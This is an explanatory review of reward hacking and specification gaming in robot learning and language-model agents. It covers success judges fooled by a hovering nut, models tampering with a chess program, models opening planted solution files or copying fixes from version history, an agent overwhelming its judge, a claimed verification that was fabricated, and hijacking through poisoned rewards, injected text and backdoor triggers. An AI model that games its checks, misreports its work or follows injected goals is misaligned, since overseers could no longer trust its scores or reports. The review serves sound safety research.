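### How a small error rate takes over

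Even a much better judge can reward mostly failures when successes are rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that a judge accepts 90% of successes and 5% of failures, and that a robot succeeds in 2% of its attempts early in training. In 1,000 attempts, the judge would accept 18 of the 20 successes and 49 of the 980 failures, so about 73% of the 67 rewarded attempts would be failures.

The same judge would look fine in a test with equal numbers of successes and failures, because only about 5% of the attempts it accepted would be failures. With the robot that succeeds 2% of the time, the judge would have to accept no more than about 0.2% of failures to keep failures below 10% of the rewarded attempts.

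If the judge's mistakes were random, the robot could still learn. A success would earn 0.9 points on average and a failure 0.05, so training would favour success, though slowly. The mistakes are a bigger problem when they depend on something the robot can repeat.

Suppose the arm held the nut just above the peg in all 49 accepted failures. From the camera's angle the task looks finished, and the judge always accepts it. Hovering then earns 1 point per attempt while a real success earns 0.9, and hovering is easier. The table shows what might happen as training continues.

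| Out of 1,000 attempts | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 20 | 40 |
| Hovering above the peg | 49 | 500 |
| Other failures | 931 | 460 |
| Attempts the judge accepts | 67 | 536 |
| Share of accepted attempts that are failures | 73% | 93% |

The success rate measured by the judge has risen from about 7% to 54%, while the true rate has risen from 2% to 4%. The judge is unchanged, but it now accepts 52% of failures, up from 5%, because training has made the one kind of failure it can't recognize much more common.

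Wan and colleagues set a higher standard for judges that supply rewards than for judges that sort existing recordings, because errors in a reward do more damage. A judge's errors tend to average out when it sorts recordings that robots made without access to its scores. If the judge supplies the reward, however, training favors behavior that it wrongly scores highly, and one rare mistake can be enough to make the score useless.

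### Rewriting the judge's instruction

Gumbsch and colleagues tried to improve the judge by rewriting its instruction. Their method, Demo2Reward, needs a few demonstrations in which a person has marked when the task is complete. A second vision-language model receives one of these demonstrations, the current instruction, the judge's error rates and some examples of its mistakes, and writes a new instruction. The system tests the new instruction on the demonstration clips and keeps it if the score improves. It repeats this process 100 times before the robot starts training.

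The score is TNR + 0.01 × TPR, where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. A perfect judge scores 1.01. Because TPR has such a small weight, the score depends mainly on avoiding false acceptances.

The repair also has a loophole, because a judge that rejects everything scores 1.00. Sometimes the search found an instruction that made the judge always answer 0, and the search rarely recovered after that. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore ran the search ten times for each task and kept the best instruction.

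The table shows the percentage of clips that the judge accepted before and after the repair.

| Task | Finished clips, before | Finished clips, after | Unfinished clips, before | Unfinished clips, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can in container (PickPlace-Can) | 100 | 68.8 | 26.1 | 0 |
| Nut on peg (Assemble-Nut) | 0.6 | 14.9 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Square nut on square peg (NutAssembly-Square) | 33.3 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 0 |
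| Pulling a box with a stick (Stick-Pull) | 0 | 41.3 | 0 | 0 |

The repaired judge still missed about 85% of the clips in which the robot completed Assemble-Nut. Missing a success is much less harmful than accepting a failure, because it wastes an attempt but doesn't teach the robot to do the wrong thing. On Stick-Pull, the original judge rejected every clip, so the robot could have learned nothing from it.

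The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they seem, because Gumbsch and colleagues measured them on the same clips they had used to choose the instruction. All the clips came from successful demonstrations, so none showed an arm dropping the nut beside the peg, let alone an arm that had learned to fool the judge.

Robots trained with the repaired judge did more of the real task, which is the better test of the repair. Gumbsch and colleagues compared the judges on four tasks in the MetaWorld simulator, with ten training runs each. The repair increased success rates by up to 40%. When the task was to push a mug under a coffee machine, training with the repaired judge worked nearly as well as training with the simulator's true reward. Even with the true reward, success rates peaked at only around 60–80%, so these tasks were difficult for the learning method.

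They also trained a real arm to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher with the repaired judge than with the original one, and about the same as with a hand-written success check. That check measured only whether the robot's hand was within a few centimetres of the right position, so it would also have counted an attempt as a success if the lid had slipped out of the hand. The experiment had only three training runs per method.

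Some of the rewritten instructions contain possible new loopholes. In one instruction for closing a box, the only criteria are that the gripper has lifted the box off the table and that a green dot is visible on top, which doesn't literally require the box to be closed. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that such odd descriptions reflect how the judge perceives the pictures, and robots trained with different instructions for this task had similar success rates. But with a longer or more thorough search, a robot might find a way to satisfy the wording without doing the task.

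The researchers also warn that an instruction could overfit to the demonstrations and fail when the visual conditions change. In a home, moving a lamp could change those conditions.

### Bigger and stricter judges

A larger general-purpose model doesn't necessarily make a safer judge. In Gumbsch and colleagues' tests, a 32-billion-parameter judge performed no better than the 8-billion version, and sometimes worse. Asking the judge to explain its answer also made it perform worse. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found the same weakness in much stronger models. When GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the rewards, the failures came mainly from reward hacking, in which robots learned behaviours that raised the predicted progress without solving the task.

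SOLE-R1, a judge model built to reason about videos of robots, more often failed in the opposite way. It correctly judged that the robot hadn't succeeded, but gave rewards that were too flat or noisy to learn from. Like the missed successes on Assemble-Nut, this failure is preferable because the robot may stay incompetent but doesn't become skilled at the wrong thing.

All the tested judges missed brief events, misjudged objects that were partly out of view, and gave credit to scenes that looked close to the goal. In *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model made for robotics, gave full marks to an attempt in which the robot was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged. It gave two out of five to another attempt in which the robot did open a drawer.

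RoboReward also offers a judge trained on a large collection of robot videos. Its creators successfully trained robots with it, but when Gumbsch and colleagues tried it in simulation, it produced no consistently successful policies. They suspect that the judge, trained mostly on real-world videos, transferred poorly to simulated ones. How well a judge works on one robot seems to be weak evidence of how well it will work on another.

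Another option is to make the judge stricter. *VLAW* (2026) found that a judge asked for a plain yes or no accepted too many failed attempts. The researchers therefore counted an attempt as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false acceptances. This should help with doubtful cases, but it won't stop a robot from learning a behaviour that the judge wrongly accepts with high confidence. For example, the judge could give "yes" a probability of 0.99 for the hovering nut.

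### Judges the robot never trained with

Robotics has little systematic evidence about how much optimization a judge can withstand. In a September 2026 survey, Wan and colleagues found that reports of how well a judge resists hacking usually come from its creators, and that no shared benchmark existed for comparing judges. *CriticHack* (October 2026) evaluates visual rewards while robot policies are optimized against them, so this gap may already be closing.

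The accuracy figures that Wan and colleagues collected all came from attempts that nobody had optimized to fool the judge. Such figures can mislead even when no robot is trying to earn a reward. In the survey, one judge's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between real recordings and AI-generated videos of the same tasks. Training can change the attempts far more than switching from real to generated video does.

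The same problem undermines statistical guarantees. Some systems test a judge on attempts with known outcomes and use its errors to calculate a safety margin meant to hold, for example, 95% of the time. This calculation is valid only if later attempts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Training a robot against the judge changes that distribution, so the 95% guarantee no longer applies.

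The best-controlled measurements come from language models rather than robots. In one study that Wan and colleagues cite, a weak judge's scores showed gains that an independent panel's scores did not, and the gap grew as training continued. The Assemble-Nut experiment shows a similar divergence for a robot arm, but only for one judge and one task. SOLE-R1 adds useful evidence by comparing several judges' scores with true success.

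Wan and colleagues propose a similar panel test for robots. They would save the policy at several points during training and, for each saved version, show the attempts that the training judge accepted to a panel of judges that the policy had never trained with. They would then report how many of those attempts the panel rejected at each point. The panel should reject more attempts if the robot has only learned what its training judge accepts than if it has really improved.

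They also suggest reporting the ratio Δ_panel / Δ_proxy, which measures how much of the training judge's gain also appears in the panel's score. Δ_proxy is the rise in the training judge's score between the first and last saved policies, and Δ_panel is the rise in the panel's score between the same policies. If the training judge's score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and the panel's from 0.1 to 0.3, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, so a quarter of the gain appears in the panel's score. A negative ratio means that the panel's score fell while the training judge's score rose. Researchers should also report both differences, because the ratio becomes unstable when the training judge's score has barely changed.

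The panel is most useful on real robots, since a simulator can usually check true success directly. It works only if its members make different mistakes from the training judge, which may be hard to arrange. The main judge in the Gumbsch experiments, the RoboReward judge and the one in VLAW all build on Qwen3-VL models. If one of them wrongly judges that a nut is on the peg, the others may well make the same mistake, especially if they all use the same camera.

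A second camera or human reviewers would help measure the judge's errors. Wan and colleagues recommend labelling attempts from the first and last saved policies in the same way, then comparing the judge's error rates on the two sets. In the hovering-nut example, this would show that the share of failures the judge accepted had risen from 5% to 52%.

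## How hijacking and reward hacking relate to specification gaming

A robot that holds a nut above its peg and one that takes medicine to the wrong station both fail their users, but for different reasons. Separating three objectives makes the difference clearer: what the user wants, what somebody specified, and what the planner acts on. The specification can be an instruction, a signed mission, a reward function or a success check.

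Goal hijacking makes the planner act on something other than the specification. For example, the instruction still specifies bread, but the planner works towards a tomato. Specification gaming instead exploits a gap between the specification and what the user wants. A robot that hides the loaf behind the toaster fully satisfies the photograph check, so the fault is in the check.

In an ordinary error, the planner gets the task wrong without anyone redirecting it and without earning a better score for the mistake. Such errors are common. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) had Qwen2.5 14B split 20 simple gridworld tasks into subgoals, without an attacker. On average, a plan had eight subgoals, 5.3 of which matched nothing in a hand-written reference plan, and covered only 54.8% of the reference. The comparison relied on shared words, so it probably counted some correct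 subgoals as wrong.

### The seven cases side by side

In the table, "specification" means what the user or designer wrote, before anyone tampered with it. "Optimization" means training or searching for a higher score on the specification.

| Case | Entry point | Whose goal is served | Was the specification sound? | Does more optimization make it worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed signs, Burbano and colleagues | Camera image | The attacker's | Yes | Not by itself |
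| False scene descriptions, Liu and colleagues | State text | The attacker's | Yes | Not by itself |
| Notices to a robot team, Nagaraja and colleagues | Task text or written observations | The attacker's | Yes | Not by itself |
| Trigger words, Al Nahian and colleagues | Model weights, plus a word in the instruction | The attacker's | The instruction was, the training examples were not | Probably, if the examples are poisoned |
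| Safe but unauthorized actions, Chepuri and Srivastava | Notes, speech and other untrusted observations | The attacker's | Yes, if the mission is complete | Not by itself |
| Gridworlds, Çağatan and Zhao | Reward function | Nobody's | No | It reinforces the loop |
| Judged robot rewards, Gumbsch and colleagues | Success judge | Nobody's | No | Yes |

The table reads "not by itself" because an attacker can also optimize, as with the tuned signs. But training a planner to do better on a sound specification does not push it towards the attacker's goal.

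The backdoor is hard to classify because the training examples are also a specification, and the attacker wrote some of them. A planner that cuts the hand when it receives the trigger is doing what it was trained to do, so it isn't gaming that specification, even though it serves a goal the user did not set.

### When a better score means a worse result

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. In symbols, two reward functions are hackable if the set of possible policies contains a π and a π′ such that

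J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the expected total rewards that policy π earns under each function.

Suppose a robot can do one of three things with the bread. In the invented numbers below, hiding the loaf has a true reward of −1, because the household thinks it has run out of bread and the loaf goes mouldy. The photograph check gives 1 point for a clear counter, minus a small penalty for effort. A fridge sensor gives 1 point only when the bread is inside.

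| Policy | True reward | Photograph check | Fridge sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the bread on the counter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hide it behind the toaster | −1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Put it in the fridge | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

The photograph check is hackable because switching from the fridge to the toaster raises the robot's score from 0.8 to 0.9 but lowers its true reward from 1 to −1. The fridge sensor is unhackable among these three policies. It gives the counter and the toaster the same score, but no switch between policies raises the sensor's score while lowering the true reward.

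The sensor loses this property once the robot may choose at random. Suppose a policy puts the bread in the fridge 20% of the time and hides it the other 80%. It averages 0.2 points from the sensor, but its average true reward is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. Leaving the bread on the counter scores 0 on both, so switching to this policy raises the sensor reward by 0.2 and lowers the true reward by 0.6.

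Skalse and colleagues prove that nearly every proxy is hackable when policies can use any action probabilities. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does (for example, by doubling the true reward), or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The paper's abstract mentions only the second exception, which makes the result sound slightly stronger than it is.

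The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current step, not on the earlier history. The proof uses the fact that

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F^π(s, a),

where F^π(s, a) is how often the policy is expected to take action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. Total reward is therefore a weighted sum of these visit counts. If the proxy and the true reward weight them in genuinely different ways, some small change in behaviour will raise one total and lower the other. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help, because small changes are still available among them.

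The result is more encouraging for a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic policies. As long as the policies don't all behave alike, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that neither copies its ranking of the policies nor gives them all the same value. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is safe, but rewarding it only for the attic is not, because cleaning the attic alone then scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while their true rewards are 1 and 2.

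A planner that always picks the same plan from a fixed list of skills would fall under this second result. The designer would know that a safe proxy exists, but not whether the chosen proxy is safe.

A hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking, because the definition requires only that a harmful change of policy exist, not that training would find it. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser test, which starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, where the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Under this test, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

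The two definitions can disagree about Boat Race. A boat that sails six laps and wastes its last two moves earns 22 observed and 48 hidden points, while a perfect loop earns 25 and 0, so the reward is hackable under the 2022 definition. The result of the looser test depends on the base policy, because the looping boat does better than the untrained 7B model, whose hidden reward was about −23, but much worse than a competent sailor. The stricter definition shows whether the reward can be hacked at all, but a designer needs the looser test to find out whether training has made a robot worse.

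### From Lego blocks to terminals

Some of the best-known early examples of specification gaming involve robots. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) drew on a collection of about 60 cases that DeepMind researchers had assembled. In one, a simulated arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead. In another, a robot hand hovered between the camera and an object so that a human evaluator thought the hand was grasping it.

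Those agents found their shortcuts by trial and error during training. More recent language models can find shortcuts in a task they have just been given. In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, some reasoning models that had to beat a stronger chess opponent tried to tamper with the opponent's chess program instead. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) point out in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that this was a single toy setting.

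They built eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one of the other three, the model has to summarize several articles, but one file is empty and success depends only on the format of the answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed this and invented a summary. In four pairs of open models compared before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, the training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings but only 43% in the others, so figures from coding probably overstate what the same training would do to a household planner.

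*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a weak check causes the problem. Models had to find a rule that explains which trains go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". Some models listed the direction of each train instead, which satisfied a check that looked only at those trains. A second check renamed the trains, so a list failed but a real rule still worked. GPT-5-mini used the shortcut 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

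The team then trained two identical models, one rewarded using the weak check and the other using the check with renamed trains. Use of the shortcut increased during training with the weak check but stayed close to zero with the renamed trains. This remedy changed the reward, whereas the failed remedies in the gridworld study did not.

Several 2026 studies cover terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands into a computer to write software or configure a system. Most of them measure how many tasks have a loophole:

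- Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, found that frontier models could hack 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) given only the task description.
- *Terminal Wrench* (2026) confirmed 331 hackable tasks out of 1,860 (18%) after explicitly prompting models to cheat.
- *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) counted 409 out of 1,860 (22%), including 47 of the 89 tasks in the widely used Terminal Bench 2.0.

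The last two studies report the same number of tasks and the same 3,632 successful hacks, so they probably describe the same runs and differ in how strictly they confirmed a loophole.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) measured how often models use a loophole when nobody asks them to. They planted a folder with the solution and the tests in 89 tasks and recorded whether each model opened the files. The table shows the percentage of runs in which it did.

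| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 16.3 |

Someone who deploys a household robot is usually in the situation shown in the middle column. They can tell the planner not to cheat, but they can't warn it about a loophole they haven't thought of. The general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the five models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often with the warning than without it.

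### What a body changes

Physical difficulty stops many hijacked plans, and it should hinder reward hacks in a similar way. A coding agent can open a file of answers with one command, but a robot has to reach, grasp and lift to take a shortcut, and any of those movements can fail.

Some shortcuts exist only in simulation. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which a real robot probably couldn't do. They argue that the underlying problem was a false assumption about the physics, and that designers make false assumptions about the real world too.

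Physical tasks also have loopholes that software tasks don't. A robot's success check usually depends on what a camera can see, whereas a program can compare a file with the right answer byte by byte. Placing the hand in front of the object exploited the camera's viewpoint.

The larger difference is that a robot can do permanent damage, such as breaking a mug, whereas an engineer can rebuild a test computer in minutes after an agent has cheated on it. One of the gridworlds that Gallego used isolates this problem. The agent can push a box into a corner, where it can't be retrieved, and only the hidden reward penalizes this. For a robot, a shortcut that breaks something in 1% of attempts could matter more than a coding shortcut that appears in 30%.

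Irreversible damage also makes it harder to find loopholes safely. Software testers can run thousands of attempts to see what goes wrong. Robot makers would have to run most of theirs in a simulator, which lacks some real shortcuts and allows others that wouldn't work in a real kitchen.

### Cheating or a weak check

A success check can also pass bad work that nobody designed to fool it. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) separated such passes from deliberate gaming in a September audit of 3,810 passing attempts at software and office tasks. They called a pass unearned if the agent had not really done the task. They counted it as a violation only if there was evidence that a concrete way around the evaluation existed, that the agent knowingly chose to use it, and that this affected, or was meant to affect, the grade.

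In one violation, the user had disclosed the first six characters of the right answer, and the agent invented a constant that made its own answer start with them. In another case, the agent wrote all seven requested tests and they worked, but it put them in a new file when the grading rules required an existing one. The check should have rejected this work, but there was no sign that the agent had tried to cheat.

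The table shows both kinds of unearned pass as a percentage of the tasks each model passed in the team's comparison set. SWE-bench Pro consists of software repairs, and Agents' Last Exam covers professional computer work.

| Benchmark | Model | Violations | Other unearned passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.1 Codex | 1.9 | 27.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.3 | 1.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 4.2 |
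| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Fable 5 | 73.5 | 0.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Claude Fable 5 | 9.5 | 38.1 |

A combined rate would show unearned passes on SWE-bench Pro rising from 30% for GPT-5.1 Codex to 70% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would hide the change from work that fell short to deliberate copying, mostly of solutions left in the code's version history. The two newest models have much lower rates, but Luo and colleagues don't attribute this to better alignment, because some models may have had easier access to those solutions than others. The last row covers only 21 tasks.

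The attempts counted in the second column of percentages were not necessarily innocent. In one, an agent claimed to have verified facts that were missing from the page it had fetched, which was probably fabrication. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 attempts independently and agreed on the three-way verdict for 31 of them, so people find this distinction hard to make too.

The distinction matters because the repairs differ. A check that accepts tests in the wrong file needs a better rule. If an agent has copied a solution, someone has to remove its access to the solution, which is easy to get wrong. In one task, the team blocked the route the agent had used, and a replay of the old attempt failed. But a second copy remained elsewhere on the computer, and the agent found it in one of seven new attempts. Similarly, a judge for a robot task that no longer accepts a nut held above the peg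 could still accept one held beside it, so nobody could trust the repair until the robot had trained against the repaired judge.

A repaired check must also still accept real successes. Zhong and colleagues use one model to look for exploits, a second to fix the check, and a third to confirm that proper solutions still pass. On KernelBench, a set of programming tasks, this cut the success rate of known exploits from 62% to 0%. The rewritten robot judges had no safeguard like the third model during the search, so some came to reject everything.

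### When an attacker changes the score

An attacker could also target the reward. Suppose someone tampers with a household robot's success judge so that it counts leaving the bread on the doorstep as success, and the robot then trains on its judgments. The instruction and the scene description are accurate, and the training works as designed. But the attacker has changed the specification, so training teaches the planner to follow the altered version.

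This is goal hijacking, because the robot pursues an attacker's goal, but it works through the same mechanism as reward hacking. The harm would continue after the attacker loses access, because restoring the judge doesn't undo what the robot has learned. None of the seven cases tests such an attack.

There is some evidence of agents interfering with their own judges. *Gaia2* (2026) describes a digital agent that learned during training to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code. This overwhelmed the language model that judged part of the work, which then marked failed attempts as successful. Adding a check on the style of the output solved the problem. No outsider was involved, so this was reward hacking rather than goal hijacking, but it shows that anyone who controls the text a judge reads may be able to control the verdict.

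In a more extreme form, called reward tampering, an agent corrupts the sensors or computer memory that produce its reward. Skalse and colleagues treat this as a special case of reward hacking, with the corrupted reward as the proxy and the uncorrupted one as the true reward. Their definition would also cover an outside attacker, because it doesn't depend on why the two rewards differ. The defences do depend on the cause, since a better-designed reward won't stop an intruder who can rewrite it, and a digital signature ensures that the robot receives the reward unaltered but doesn't correct a bad design.

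### Whether reward hacking requires intent

Researchers disagree about what makes a high score a hack. Luo and colleagues normally require evidence that the agent knew what it was doing. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count any high-scoring action that the developers or users did not intend. They also note that some people use "reward hacking" only for exploiting a reward during training, while others use it for exploiting any evaluation at any time.

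In one run of the terminal experiment by Roth and colleagues, GLM-5.2 ran the solution file despite orders not to read the contents of the planted folder, then reasoned that the ban covered reading but perhaps not running. In another, Claude Opus 5, which had been given no warning, read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. The published rates count both runs as hacks because the monitor records any access to the files. A test of intent would distinguish sharply between the two runs, as would most users.

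Intent is a much less useful criterion for a robot arm. The policy that learned to collect reward without putting the nut on the peg gives no reasons for its movements, so researchers have no stated reasoning to check for a knowing choice. They can more easily test whether optimization caused the behaviour, by training one copy of the policy with the faulty judge and another with the simulator's true reward, then comparing how often each holds the nut in the air. If the behaviour is equally common in both, the judge is weak but the robot hasn't learned to exploit it.

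This test also fits the gridworld results, where only the trained models had a reward to exploit. Intent matters again when a language model plans the shortcut in words, because a monitor may then be able to catch the plan before the robot moves.
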